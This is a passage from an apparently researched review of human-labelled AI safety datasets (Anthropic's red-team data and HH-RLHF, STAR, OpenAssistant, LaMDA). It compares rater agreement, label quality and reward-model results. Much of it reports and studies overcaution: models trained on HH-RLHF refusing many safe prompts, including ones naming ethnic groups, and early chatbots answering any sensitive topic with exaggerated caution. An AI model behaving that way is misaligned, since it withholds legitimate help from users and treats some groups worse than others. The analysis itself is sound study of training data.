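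To compare STAR's coverage with that of Anthropic's transcripts, Weidinger and colleagues sampled up to 4,000 conversations from each and sorted them into 20 clusters of similar text. The table shows seven of the clusters.

| Theme | Anthropic (3,767 conversations) | STAR (3,976 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 797 | 39 |
| Creative writing and explicit sexual content | 613 | 65 |
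| Crime and malicious use | 564 | 126 |
| Hate against demographic groups | 346 | 385 |
| Gender and race bias, mainly about women | 140 | 1,013 |
| Medical topics and wellness | 139 | 564 |
| Racism | 75 | 645 |

STAR's detailed instructions moved attacks to the themes DeepMind had chosen, but they didn't spread attacks more evenly across themes, since the three largest clusters hold 56% of STAR's sample and 52% of Anthropic's. Weidinger and colleagues call STAR's clustering low in one place and similar to the other datasets' in another, and these counts support the second description.

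Attributing the differences in the measured counts to the instructions is an inference, because the two projects also used different attackers and models, and STAR's conversations averaged 16 turns. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that they compared existing datasets instead of running a controlled experiment. Still, the instructions are very likely the main reason for the differences, because STAR's largest themes match them so closely.

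If the sample in the table is representative, Anthropic's full dataset has about 1,400 conversations on medical topics and wellness. Researchers could relabel these for Sparrow's rule against medical advice.

STAR also tested whether ratings depend on who does the rating. On hate speech and stereotypes, raters from the targeted group marked the rule as broken in 45% of cases. For raters from outside the group, the paper's text gives 30%, but its table gives 39%. Even 39% looks slightly low, because the table gives 41% for each rule separately, and a combined rate can't be lower than both. The real gap is probably four to six percentage points, rather than the fifteen implied by the text.

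Most of the gap comes from hate speech, where the rates were 50% for raters in the group and 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes they were 44% and 41%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Only 17% of the dialogues had both kinds of rater, so some of the gap could reflect differences between the dialogues.

The raters' written explanations may explain the numbers. Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the model let a user's prejudiced remark pass. Applying a rule on microaggressions depends on judging cases like these, so the labels could change with the rater pool even if the rule's wording stayed the same. Anthropic's transcripts can't be used to check this, because its anonymous survey can't be linked to individual ratings.

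Matching the attackers to the targeted group made no clear difference. Matched attackers got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations, compared with 29% for outsiders. So for these two rules, a team with a limited budget would do better to match its raters than its attackers.

Detailed instructions and matched raters didn't remove disagreement in STAR. When Weidinger and colleagues reduced the ratings to whether a rule was broken, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.47, no better than the agreement among Anthropic's reviewers. Some raters had interpreted the rules differently, for instance on whether a fictional story containing a harmful stereotype counts as promoting it.

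## Anthropic's HH-RLHF preferences in place of in-house harmlessness labels

Anthropic's red-team transcripts can train a classifier, but RLHF also requires comparisons between replies. The usual public source is Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The harmlessness labels, like the transcripts, come from red-teaming.

### How Anthropic collected the preferences

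*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two separate tasks. In the helpfulness task, crowdworkers asked the chatbot for advice, answers or help with writing, and chose the more helpful and honest reply at each turn. In the harmlessness task, crowdworkers tried to get the chatbot to use toxic language or help with something like a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply. The conversation then continued from the chosen reply.

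In the harmlessness data, crowdworkers chose the more harmful of two replies, and the dataset records the other as preferred. Suppose someone asks how to get into a neighbour's house. One reply explains how to pick the lock, and in the other the chatbot claims not to understand. The crowdworker chooses the first, so the dataset records the second as the better answer. If both replies had explained how to break in, the dataset would have recorded the vaguer one as better, even though it was also harmful.

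The table shows which models wrote the replies.

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The project's first chatbot | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several drafts (usually 16), picked by a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Chatbots trained with RLHF | 22,000 | None |

About 95% of the harmlessness comparisons come from the first chatbot, which was trained to imitate a model prompted with examples of good behaviour but not trained on human preferences, so crowdworkers must often have had to choose between two poor replies.

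The crowdworkers were in the United States. About 80% of the data came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and the rest came from people hired through Upwork. Roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. Of its most prolific workers, the team kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, on the theory that people who write well also judge well. Unlike DeepMind with GopherCite, it didn't select workers for agreeing with the researchers.

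Bai and colleagues chose not to define harm. They wanted to test a training method without prescribing values, and they hoped that many people's intuitions would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Crowdworkers could show how strongly they preferred a reply but, unlike Sparrow's raters, couldn't mark both replies as bad. The team dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences.

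Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Bai and colleagues call this poor compared with similar projects, though they suspect the sample was unusually hard. The figure doesn't show which group was wrong, and without a definition of harm, it's possible that neither was. Agreement among Sparrow's raters was much further above chance, but DeepMind compared them with each other, not with researchers.

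Even so, the labels contained information about harm. Anthropic's reward models gave significantly lower scores to chatbot replies labeled "harmful" in BAD. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, reports that a chatbot trained on both halves of the data was significantly more harmless than one trained on the helpfulness half alone.

### How the data encouraged refusals

Some of Anthropic's early chatbots responded to anything remotely sensitive with the same exaggerated caution, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues trace this to how they collected the harmlessness data. A chatbot can score very well on hostile prompts just by refusing, which is much easier to learn than being helpful.

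Anthropic's researchers would have preferred a "hostage negotiator", a chatbot that explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the user out of it. But crowdworkers kept steering conversations towards the more harmful reply, so the data beyond the first turn didn't show how to respond skilfully to a hostile user.

Bai and colleagues recommend that other teams ask crowdworkers to pick the better reply instead of the worse one. With only two replies, both instructions produce the same label, so the choice of instruction matters mainly because it determines how the conversation continues. An outside group therefore can't fix the problem by relabelling HH-RLHF and would need new conversations. These may be hard to collect, because in early trials crowdworkers sometimes found it confusing to pick the least harmful reply while trying to provoke harm, and they made mistakes. Anthropic partly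 fixed the original problem by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning.

The team also measured how much the helpfulness and harmlessness data conflict. It trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons and varied the share of harmlessness data from 0% to 100%. A reward model trained on only one kind of data did significantly worse than chance on the other. This makes sense if raters usually prefer the more informative reply to an ordinary request and the less informative reply to a hostile one.

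Training on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data largely solved the problem, especially for larger models. When the team gave the harmlessness data ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a reward model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion.

Bai and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on both halves may first identify which half a prompt belongs to and then score the replies accordingly. The halves are easy to tell apart. In another experiment, a detector built on the 52-billion-parameter model separated them with an AUC of 0.94 using only ten harmful prompts. But a model that relies on a prompt's subject can easily misclassify a safe question about a sensitive subject as hostile.

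### trlX and the spread of HH-RLHF

Anthropic released the labels, but outside groups also needed software that could train large models on them. *trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023) presents a free library for RLHF with a worked example on Anthropic's data. The library's memory-saving methods let someone train a medium-sized model on a single consumer graphics card. With both code and labels available, HH-RLHF was the obvious choice for groups without their own raters.

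By 2024, people had downloaded the dataset at least 109,200 times and used it to train more than 156 models (Obi, Pant and colleagues, *Value Imprint*, 2024). Google also used the dataset in its research on AI-written preferences. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite Bai and colleagues and found that fewer than half were about safety. Most used the dataset to compare training methods or cited the work as background.

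Havrilla and colleagues' own rerun left out the harmlessness labels. They trained on the helpful part of the dataset, which they describe as containing 118,000 interactions in total, the number of helpfulness comparisons alone. They also told the judges to ignore harmfulness when choosing the more helpful reply to a harmful request. The judges rated harmfulness separately.

The rerun went well as a test of the helpfulness labels. Its best reward model, with 6 billion parameters, picked the preferred reply 72% of the time. Anthropic's final reward model scored 74% and 70% on the two parts of the dataset that the rerun used, so the outside group lost little accuracy with the same labels and a different model. Judges preferred each chatbot trained with reinforcement learning to a fine-tuned version of the same size at least 60% of the time, for models from 160 million to 20 billion parameters.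 Havrilla and colleagues call their win rates comparable to the original work's, but the original work didn't use baselines of matching size.

Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned most of its models to copy the preferred replies. For the 20-billion-parameter model, this cut accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, from 25.9% to 4.1%. When the team skipped this step, accuracy after reinforcement learning was 22.7%. A reply can be better than the alternative but still a poor example to copy, which matters for later reruns that used the harmlessness half of the dataset.

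### What the "harmless" replies contain

Chehbouni and colleagues checked how many of the preferred replies in the harmlessness data were good. They developed a set of categories by reading 400 conversations, then sorted a random 10% of the 42,000 harmlessness conversations (4,200) by hand. They looked only at how the chatbot had responded and didn't question the crowdworkers' ideas of harm.

| Category | What the preferred reply does | Share |
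|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the subject is harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Produces nonsense, repeats the request, fails to understand it or asks for more information | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Gives the attacker what they asked for, or expresses harmful opinions about a minority group | 43.7% |

Fewer than one in eight of these replies are what a developer would want from a safe chatbot. A model trained to copy them would learn to give confused or harmful replies far more often than good refusals.

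The numbers are weaker evidence about the raters. Chehbouni and colleagues write that annotators preferred a failed reply to a toxic one, but according to Bai and colleagues, the crowdworkers were picking the more harmful reply, so the failed one was the reply they didn't pick. A reply can also be harmful and still be correctly labelled as the less harmful of two. Even a very careful rater with the same instructions and replies would have produced many of the same "harmless" examples. The main causes of these examples seem to be a weak chatbot and a task with no way to reject both replies.

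Only one of the paper's authors labelled each conversation in the audit, so there is no agreement figure for the labels. The categories also seem to leave no place for an ordinary good answer to a harmless question, although some crowdworkers asked such questions, including what the chatbot would write in alphabet soup and whether time flows only forwards. The 11.8% could therefore be a little low. With 4,200 conversations, sampling error is only about one percentage point, so differences in judgement are the larger source of uncertainty.

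### What models learned from the full dataset

Chehbouni and colleagues then trained GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B on the data. They chose old models because newer ones might already have had safety training, which would make it hard to isolate the dataset's effect. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred replies and then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies without a separate reward model.

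They trained each model on the helpful half alone, on the full dataset, and on a filtered version that excludes prompts mentioning any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They tested the resulting models on XSTest, which contains unsafe prompts and safe prompts that may look unsafe. Each model wrote 25 replies to every prompt.

| Model | Training data | Refused safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
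|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpful half | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| GPT-2 large | Full | 33.74% | 61.24% |
| GPT-2 large | Filtered | 23.18% | 49.18% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful half | 0.08% | 1.40% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.00% | 44.24% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17.17% | 39.34% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful half | 0.13% | 0.98% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full | 25.95% | 62.54% |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21.41% | 59.30% |

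Models trained on only the helpful half refused almost nothing. Adding the harmlessness half made all three refuse many more unsafe prompts, but they also began to refuse between a sixth and a third of the safe ones. They refused unsafe prompts roughly two to three times as often as safe ones, so they had learned something about the difference.

Data with so few proper refusals can have this effect partly because DPO learns from the difference between two replies. If the preferred reply is usually the less forthcoming one, the model learns to be less forthcoming, even if neither reply is a refusal.

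Another reason is the way the team counted refusals. A program searched the replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "i am a computer program". It would count "I'm so sorry I don't understand what you were asking" as a refusal, and Chehbouni and colleagues noticed that the models often produced replies like this. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the replies from GPT-2 trained on the full data, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful half. The measured rise in refusals therefore mixes caution with confusion. The team also cut off replies at 50 tokens (a few dozen words), so the program couldn't detect whether a chatbot went on to answer after an apology.

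The results are evidence that HH-RLHF can produce over-refusal, but not that it would do so to the same degree in a larger model trained differently. Anthropic used reinforcement learning without first training its chatbots to copy the preferred replies. The conflict between the two halves also affected its larger reward models much less, and the largest model in the audit has 2.8 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues report that their 52-billion-parameter chatbots trained on both halves were very helpful and much less harmful, so the audit's smaller models and different training method could account for some of the refusals.

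### Refusals tied to identity terms

Chehbouni and colleagues tested whether refusals depended on who a prompt was about. They inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 50 prompts about discrimination from XSTest, which gave 2,500 prompts. GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of the safe prompts about African Americans, 88% of those about Hispanic people, 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". The wording was otherwise the same, so the term itself must have made the difference.

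The pattern roughly follows where the terms appear in the training data. "Old", "young" and "American" are more common in the helpful half, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmlessness half, where crowdworkers were often trying to provoke racist replies. The model probably learned to treat a group's name as a sign of a hostile prompt. A chatbot serves some groups worse if it refuses harmless questions about them but answers such questions about others, and a test of toxic output wouldn't detect this.

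The filtered run tested this explanation. Without the identity terms in training, the models refused fewer safe prompts for nearly every term. The results on XSTest as a whole are less convincing. GPT-2's refusal rate fell by about 11 points on safe prompts but also by 12 points on unsafe ones, so it had become less cautious in general and no better at telling them apart. OPT improved slightly. Pythia got worse on both types of prompt, with its refusal rate rising slightly on safe prompts and falling by about 5 points on unsafe ones.

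Identity terms therefore explain some of the refusals but far from all, since the models still refused 17% to 23% of safe prompts after filtering. The filter also changed the size of the dataset and possibly the balance between its halves. A further run that removed the same number of prompts at random would show how much of the improvement came from removing the terms. Chehbouni and colleagues designed the filtered data only as a test and don't recommend it as a better version of HH-RLHF.

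### Relabelling the comparisons

In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) had three members of their lab relabel 160 comparisons, 80 from each half of the dataset. The annotators could choose either reply or mark both as good or both as bad, and the majority decided. In 25% of cases they preferred the reply that the dataset records as worse, and in another 25% they marked both as bad.

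They therefore chose the same reply as the original crowdworker on at most half of the comparisons. When they preferred one reply, they agreed with the crowdworker at most two-thirds of the time, close to the 63% that Anthropic found. The sample is small, so each 25% could be off by about seven points.

The new annotators didn't agree very well with each other either. Their Fleiss's kappa was 0.46, about the same as among Sparrow's preference raters. Yeh and colleagues attributed only 2% of the low-agreement comparisons to plain mistakes in the original labels. Most involved subjective questions, different ideas of what makes a reply good, or different thresholds for what makes one unacceptable. Better raters wouldn't remove such disagreement, though clearer instructions might.

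People can agree about the same conversations when the question is more definite. Obi and colleagues had five researchers sort 200 items from HH-RLHF by the human value each item expressed, such as seeking information or justice, with an inter-rater agreement (alpha) of 0.85. The researchers had discussed the categories at length and practised on the data beforehand, while Anthropic's crowdworkers had no such preparation for judging what was "harmful".

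Yeh and colleagues' annotators marked some comparisons as "both bad", and in 39% of these, both replies contained harmful suggestions. In one, a user planning to rob a neighbour asks whether to go late at night, and neither reply discourages the robbery. Yeh and colleagues argue that the original crowdworkers had to pick at random in such cases. That is probably too strong, because Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences.

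The 39% comes to about 16 comparisons, or at most 20% of the 80 from the harmlessness half. Chehbouni and colleagues found harmful preferred replies in 43.7% of that half. The figures may differ because the two teams asked different questions. If both replies help a burglar but one helps less, Yeh and colleagues' annotators could still mark that one as better, whereas Chehbouni and colleagues would label it harmful.

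### Searching for contradictions with a language model

Hand-labelling a dataset of this size is slow, so *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to search for conflicting labels. The name refers to the Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each member contributes to a group's result, where the members here are training examples.

Their method finds the 15 comparisons with the most similar prompts and shows them to a language model one at a time as examples. It measures how each example changes the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice:

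shift = ln(probability with the example) − ln(probability without it)

If the model gives the recorded choice a 60% chance on its own and 30% when shown a similar comparison, the shift is ln 0.3 − ln 0.6, or about −0.69, which suggests that the two labels follow different standards. The team averaged the shifts for each comparison and flagged the roughly 8,500 comparisons (about 5% of the training data) with the most unusual averages, high or low. High averages can also indicate errors, because a label that starts with a very low probability has plenty of room to rise.

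Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, then compared each flagged comparison with the similar one that contradicted it most, and confirmed a contradiction in 41% of these pairs. The 41% isn't an error rate for HH-RLHF, because the team had selected comparisons that looked wrong and either label in a pair could be the incorrect one. Gemini judged the flagged comparison itself to be mislabeled in 32.4% of cases, compared with 14.9% for comparisons chosen at random.

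If the random sample is representative, Gemini would reject the labels on about 24,000 of the 160,800 training comparisons. The flagged group contains only about 2,750 of these, so the method is good at finding comparisons worth checking but misses most of the labels Gemini would reject. That could help explain why cleaning the data made little difference. A model trained with the confirmed errors reversed or deleted matched the test labels 68.96% of the time, compared with 68.45% without cleaning. The team trained only one model from scratch on each version of the data.

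The judge is also fallible. The team repeated the audit on the test data with models from Meta and Anthropic as additional judges, and all three agreed on only 48% of the flagged pairs. All three confirmed 38 of the 191 errors that Gemini had confirmed there. No people checked the verdicts, and language models may share a view of harm that Anthropic's crowdworkers didn't hold.

Isolated mistakes may matter less than one would expect from these counts. The model trained on the uncleaned data, including the labels that Gemini had rejected, yet it agreed with only 41% of those labels, apparently because the many other comparisons outweighed them. A pattern that runs through the whole harmlessness half, such as preferring evasive replies to informative ones, has no larger set of contrary comparisons to outweigh it, so it is a more likely cause of over-refusal than scattered errors.

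### Does the trade-off come from this dataset?

About half of the papers that Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, or an "alignment tax", as a consequence of making models safer. Chehbouni and colleagues object that Bai and colleagues had described the trade-off as a limitation of their data, but later researchers came to treat it as inevitable. They accept that the two aims conflict when someone asks how to kill a person, but they reject using that conflict to excuse a chatbot that refuses a safe question because it mentions an ethnic group.

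DeepMind used none of Anthropic's data for Sparrow and labeled preferences and rule violations separately. Training on preferences alone still raised the violation rate. Some tension between pleasing users and avoiding harm therefore exists without HH-RLHF, because a full answer to a dangerous question is both helpful and harmful.

Sparrow too often answered when it should have declined, which is almost the opposite of over-refusal. Its results therefore can't show that making a model safe unavoidably makes it refuse safe requests.

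At OpenAI, as at Anthropic, a chatbot trained on human safety ratings refused too much. Mu and colleagues reduced the problem by adding examples of bad refusals to the data. OpenAI had its own raters and instructions, so HH-RLHF isn't the only dataset that can cause over-refusal. The fix also shows that how much a model over-refuses depends on which replies the raters compare.

HH-RLHF's labels don't always favour refusal either. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the reward model trained on the original human labels still preferred the helpful answer for more than nine in ten safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. That model only scored existing replies, which is easier than writing them. Still, the result suggests that the audit's high refusal rates for safe prompts depend on how Chehbouni and colleagues trained their models as well as on the labels.

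A direct test would have crowdworkers attack the same chatbot in two sets of conversations, one that continues from the worse reply at each turn and one that continues from the better reply. Researchers could then train a separate copy of the same model on each set and compare how often the copies refuse safe requests. Bai and colleagues planned to collect conversations that continue from the better reply, but no known study has made the comparison.

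## OpenAssistant's volunteer labels in place of paid raters

Anthropic paid people to judge replies from its own chatbots. In April 2023, the open-source project OpenAssistant released a dataset made almost entirely by unpaid volunteers, who wrote the questions and answers and then ranked the answers. Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) describe the dataset in *OpenAssistant Conversations*. They wanted to give researchers outside a few large laboratories the human data that RLHF requires.

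### How volunteers built and ranked the conversations

Each conversation is a tree. One volunteer writes an opening question, others write competing replies in the role of the assistant, and still others continue as the user. Any path from the opening question to a later message reads as an ordinary dialogue. Volunteers did one small task at a time on the website, so a single tree usually has many authors.

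More than 13,500 volunteers wrote 161,443 messages in 35 languages and gave 461,292 quality ratings. The usable portion is smaller, because only 10,968 of the 66,497 conversation trees are complete, and these contain 92,365 messages. Another 52,159 trees contain only an opening question, because writing questions was so popular that the project ran a lottery to decide which ones to continue.

In the ranking task, volunteers ordered two or more replies to the same message. Under the guidelines, they were to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first, mark down replies that lacked adequate warnings, and rank a reply that admitted ignorance below a correct answer but above a wrong one. Volunteers could mark every reply as factually incorrect, but had no option to mark every reply as harmful.

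A program then merged the rankings, normally three per reply. For each pair of replies, it counted how many people preferred one to the other. It accepted the most lopsided results first and skipped any that contradicted those already accepted. If two people rank the replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C, the merged order is A, B, C. All three people prefer A to C, but only two prefer A to B. The merged order doesn't show that difference, and the project's reward models gave both comparisons equal weight.

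### What the tags record

Volunteers also tagged individual messages. The last column of the table is an assessment of each tag as a substitute for a safety label, based on the tag's definition in the guidelines.

| Tag or scale | What the guidelines ask | Use as a safety label |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Is there prejudice against a group protected by law in Germany, the UK, the US or the volunteer's own country? | Covers open prejudice, but the standard varies by country |
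| Sexual content | Does the message contain or request it? | Marks the subject, not whether the assistant handled it well |
| Personal information | Could private details identify someone? | Fairly direct |
| Violent to harmless | Does the message describe, encourage or play down violence? | Mixes describing violence with encouraging it |
| Not appropriate | Does a user's message lack a clear request? | None, despite the name |

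OpenAssistant has no tag for medical, legal or financial advice, or for a chatbot posing as human. A polite reply that recommended a dangerous dose of a medicine could receive no safety tag, although careful volunteers would rate its quality as low.

OpenAssistant's guidelines also conflict with some of Sparrow's rules. Volunteers could give medical advice as long as they warned the user of the dangers and said that nobody should act on the reply without a professional's opinion. A reply that diagnosed an eye infection and included these warnings would follow OpenAssistant's guidelines, but a Sparrow rater could mark it as a violation. A group that used OpenAssistant's rankings for Sparrow would therefore adopt a different policy on medical advice, even if every volunteer had ranked carefully.

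### Volunteers and trained raters

NVIDIA built its HelpSteer dataset after running into problems with OpenAssistant's data, which makes it a useful contrast. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes the protocol. Its successor, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), adds that each response in the first version had only one annotator.

| | OpenAssistant | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|
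| Raters | Volunteers worldwide | About 200 paid contractors in the US |
| Entry requirements | No test described | English assessment, training course and a test on 35 sample responses |
| Author of the replies | Volunteers | An NVIDIA model |
| Judgement | Order of preference, plus tags and ratings | Five separate ratings from 0 to 4 |
| People per judgement | Usually three rankings | One |
| Checks | Votes by other volunteers and review by moderators | At least two human reviews |

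DeepMind used a lighter version of the same approach for Sparrow's raters, with practice tasks and test questions. OpenAssistant relied on written guidelines and a points system instead. Volunteers earned extra points when others ranked their replies highly and could lose points for replies that others voted down. The points system rewards careful work, but it may also reward writing what the majority likes.

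Köpf and colleagues don't report how closely the volunteers' rankings agreed, so we can't compare the volunteers' consistency with that of Sparrow's raters. In a survey of contributors, 81% agreed that the website made it clear what to do, and 59% agreed that the messages they had rated were high quality.

HelpSteer2 shows how much a paid protocol can raise agreement between raters. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by a weighted Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, was 0.465 at first. It rose to 0.706 after Wang's team and their contractor clarified the instructions for difficult cases and tightened the checks, and to 0.791 after they removed the responses on which raters still differed widely.

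Some of that gain comes from discarding disagreement. The team used up to five raters per response and kept the three who agreed most. Its contractor also removed people who often disagreed with the others, and the final dataset leaves out about half of the annotations. As with GopherCite's screening, the excluded raters weren't necessarily careless.

### Who volunteered, and what they left out

The survey was announced on the project's Discord chat server and drew 270 answers, from about 2% of the contributors. Of those who answered, 89.1% were male, while Sparrow's raters and Anthropic's attackers were much more evenly split between men and women. The respondents' median age was 26, their education varied widely, and 41% had never contributed to a community project before. A small number of contributors wrote a large share of OpenAssistant's messages, and nobody knows how many of them took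 the survey.

Volunteers choose their own work, which probably affected what the data covers. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on OpenAssistant did poorly at summarising, rewriting and extracting information. They suggest that volunteers found tasks with long reference texts unappealing. Unpaid volunteers may well avoid upsetting tasks too.

The guidelines are a more direct reason to expect few harmful requests, because volunteers were told not to write jailbreaks or requests that the assistant could only refuse. Following them was close to the opposite of adversarial probing, so even a more diverse group of volunteers who did so would have produced little of the hostile conversation needed for Sparrow.

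Moderators then removed some of the worst messages that people submitted. Köpf and colleagues ran Detoxify, an automated toxicity detector, on 3,422 deleted messages and 71,359 retained ones. The deleted messages had higher average scores, at 0.65% versus 0.12% for identity attacks and 1.39% versus 0.18% for sexually explicit text. Their averages were still low, partly because moderators also removed messages for other reasons, such as factual errors, and removed everything that followed a deleted message.

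OpenAssistant's guidelines told volunteers to refuse in some cases, such as when a user seemed likely to use the information for self-harm, but not to dodge a question without such a reason. The rankings should therefore often compare a good answer with a worse one, and rarely an answer with a refusal. A reward model trained on them would probably favour answering, whereas the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF often favours the less forthcoming reply. There seems to be no published count of the refusals in OpenAssistant.

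### One reward model, four sets of human labels

The best evidence on OpenAssistant's labels comes from HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues trained four reward models from Meta's Llama 3 70B, each on a different human-labelled dataset, and tested them on RewardBench. The table shows how often each model scored the better reply higher.

| Training data | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
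|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 91.3% | 59.2% | 76.0% | 89.9% | 79.1% |
| HH-RLHF | 94.4% | 54.6% | 81.2% | 65.6% | 73.9% |
| HelpSteer | 93.3% | 59.7% | 56.8% | 54.9% | 66.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | 91.3% | 80.3% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 88.8% |

OpenAssistant beats HH-RLHF on average only because it leads by 24 points on reasoning, which covers maths and code. Without reasoning, HH-RLHF is ahead by about one point. Part of OpenAssistant's lead could come from a flaw in the test. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that RewardBench formats correct and incorrect maths answers differently, so a reward model can score well by preferring one format.

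On safety, HH-RLHF leads by 5.2 points, or about 38 of the 740 test pairs. This is expected given the datasets' contents, since Anthropic paid people to provoke its chatbots and OpenAssistant told volunteers not to. The lead is weak evidence that paid raters judge harm better than volunteers, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and replies.

The 76.0% is also consistent with very different behaviour. The OpenAssistant reward model could have been right about all 250 requests that a model should answer and only 64% of the 490 that a model should refuse, or about all 490 and only 29% of the 250. The data makes a pattern closer to the first more likely, but a single safety score can't confirm it.

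Other comparisons suggest that five points is a small difference. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model that another team trained on OpenAssistant scored 65.3% on safety, nearly 11 points below Llama 3 70B. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a different reward model trained on 5,000 HH-RLHF pairs scored 91.2% on the same safety test, ten points above NVIDIA's. In both cases, changing the model and training but not the source of the labels changed the score more than switching between OpenAssistant and HH-RLHF did.

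Training and testing the raters wasn't enough to produce a good safety score either. HelpSteer had the more demanding rater protocol, yet its reward model scored 19 points below OpenAssistant's on safety. HelpSteer's prompts were mostly workplace tasks, such as summarising a document, and all its replies came from one model, so the reward model could learn little about harm from the ratings.

HelpSteer2 didn't focus on safety either, but its reward model scored highest of the four. Compared with the first HelpSteer, the dataset used more realistic prompts, replies from a wider range of models and at least three raters per response. Any of these changes could have helped. The four runs also weren't perfectly matched, because the team chose the learning rate for HelpSteer2 and reused it for the other datasets. The HelpSteer2 model also learned to predict five separate ratings, which HH-RLHF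 doesn't contain.

### Chatbots trained on OpenAssistant

Köpf and colleagues fine-tuned several public models on the conversations and then applied RLHF using trlX and OpenAI's general recipe. For a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, RLHF raised the average score on standard language tests from 68.03 to 68.51 and a chat rating from 979 to 1,068, but lowered the score on a coding test from 0.20 to 0.15. The score on OpenAI's evaluation set barely changed.

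OpenAssistant's developers suspect that RLHF helped unevenly because the volunteers had ranked replies written by people. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scored replies written by a chatbot, which makes different kinds of mistakes. If they are right, having the volunteers rank chatbot replies might have fixed the problem, but paying or screening them wouldn't have.

Köpf and colleagues report no safety test of these chatbots. They say the chatbots followed the guidelines consistently but give no figures. They recommend using the chatbots, which may behave unsafely, only for academic research.

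Outside groups have mostly tested general helpfulness. *QLoRA* (2023) describes LLaMA models fine-tuned on either OpenAssistant or HH-RLHF. The HH-RLHF model scored 30 percentage points lower when GPT-4 graded answers to a set of questions. This kind of training teaches a model to imitate replies, so the gap probably reflects who wrote the replies (people for OpenAssistant, an early chatbot for HH-RLHF) more than who judged them.

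Training a model to imitate the volunteers' replies has limits too. In 2024, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 70B on OpenAssistant alone, and it scored 6.75 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.96 for the same model fine-tuned on mostly machine-written conversations. They blame the uneven quality of the volunteers' replies for the lower score.

Many other results can't be traced to OpenAssistant's labels. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a reward model trained on a mixture of OpenAssistant and Anthropic's helpfulness data. StableVicuna, an early open chatbot described in *Mini-Giants* (2023), used OpenAssistant, HH-RLHF and a third preference dataset. One widely downloaded reward model has OpenAssistant in its name, but *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) lists it as trained on HH-RLHF.

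### Later assessments and use

By 2025, NVIDIA's researchers considered the OpenAssistant dataset out of date. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues rate its quality and diversity as poor, citing simple prompts and limited checks on the volunteers. They give HH-RLHF the same ratings. They were promoting a competing dataset, but their earlier experiments support some of the criticism. They also note that OpenAssistant is the only multilingual dataset among the earlier general preference datasets they compared. Their own dataset is not a direct replacement in safety work, because they filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and replies.

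*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), since updated with work from 2026, still lists OpenAssistant among the main human-labelled datasets. But *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) compares four preference datasets chosen because researchers use them often, and these include HH-RLHF but not OpenAssistant.

No known project has used OpenAssistant to fully rebuild LaMDA, GopherCite, Sparrow or DeepMind's automated red teaming. OpenAssistant's rankings could replace some of Sparrow's ordinary preference labels, but the adversarial dialogues and rule-violation labels would have to come from another source. GopherCite would also need judgements of whether a quotation supports an answer, which OpenAssistant did not ask its volunteers to make.

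## LaMDA's safety labels and the effect of who rates

Google asked people whether each LaMDA reply, judged on its own, broke any of a list of safety rules, whereas OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked replies against each other. Google later had far more people judge some of the same conversations and recorded who they were, so LaMDA's data is the best available for testing whether the choice of raters affects safety labels.

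### What LaMDA's raters judged

Google's researchers sorted their rules, which they call safety objectives, into three categories. The first covers risks of harm, including violent content, health claims and financial advice. The second covers slurs, stereotypes and other unjust treatment of groups of people. The third covers misinformation and opinions likely to cause strong disagreement, such as support for a political candidate.

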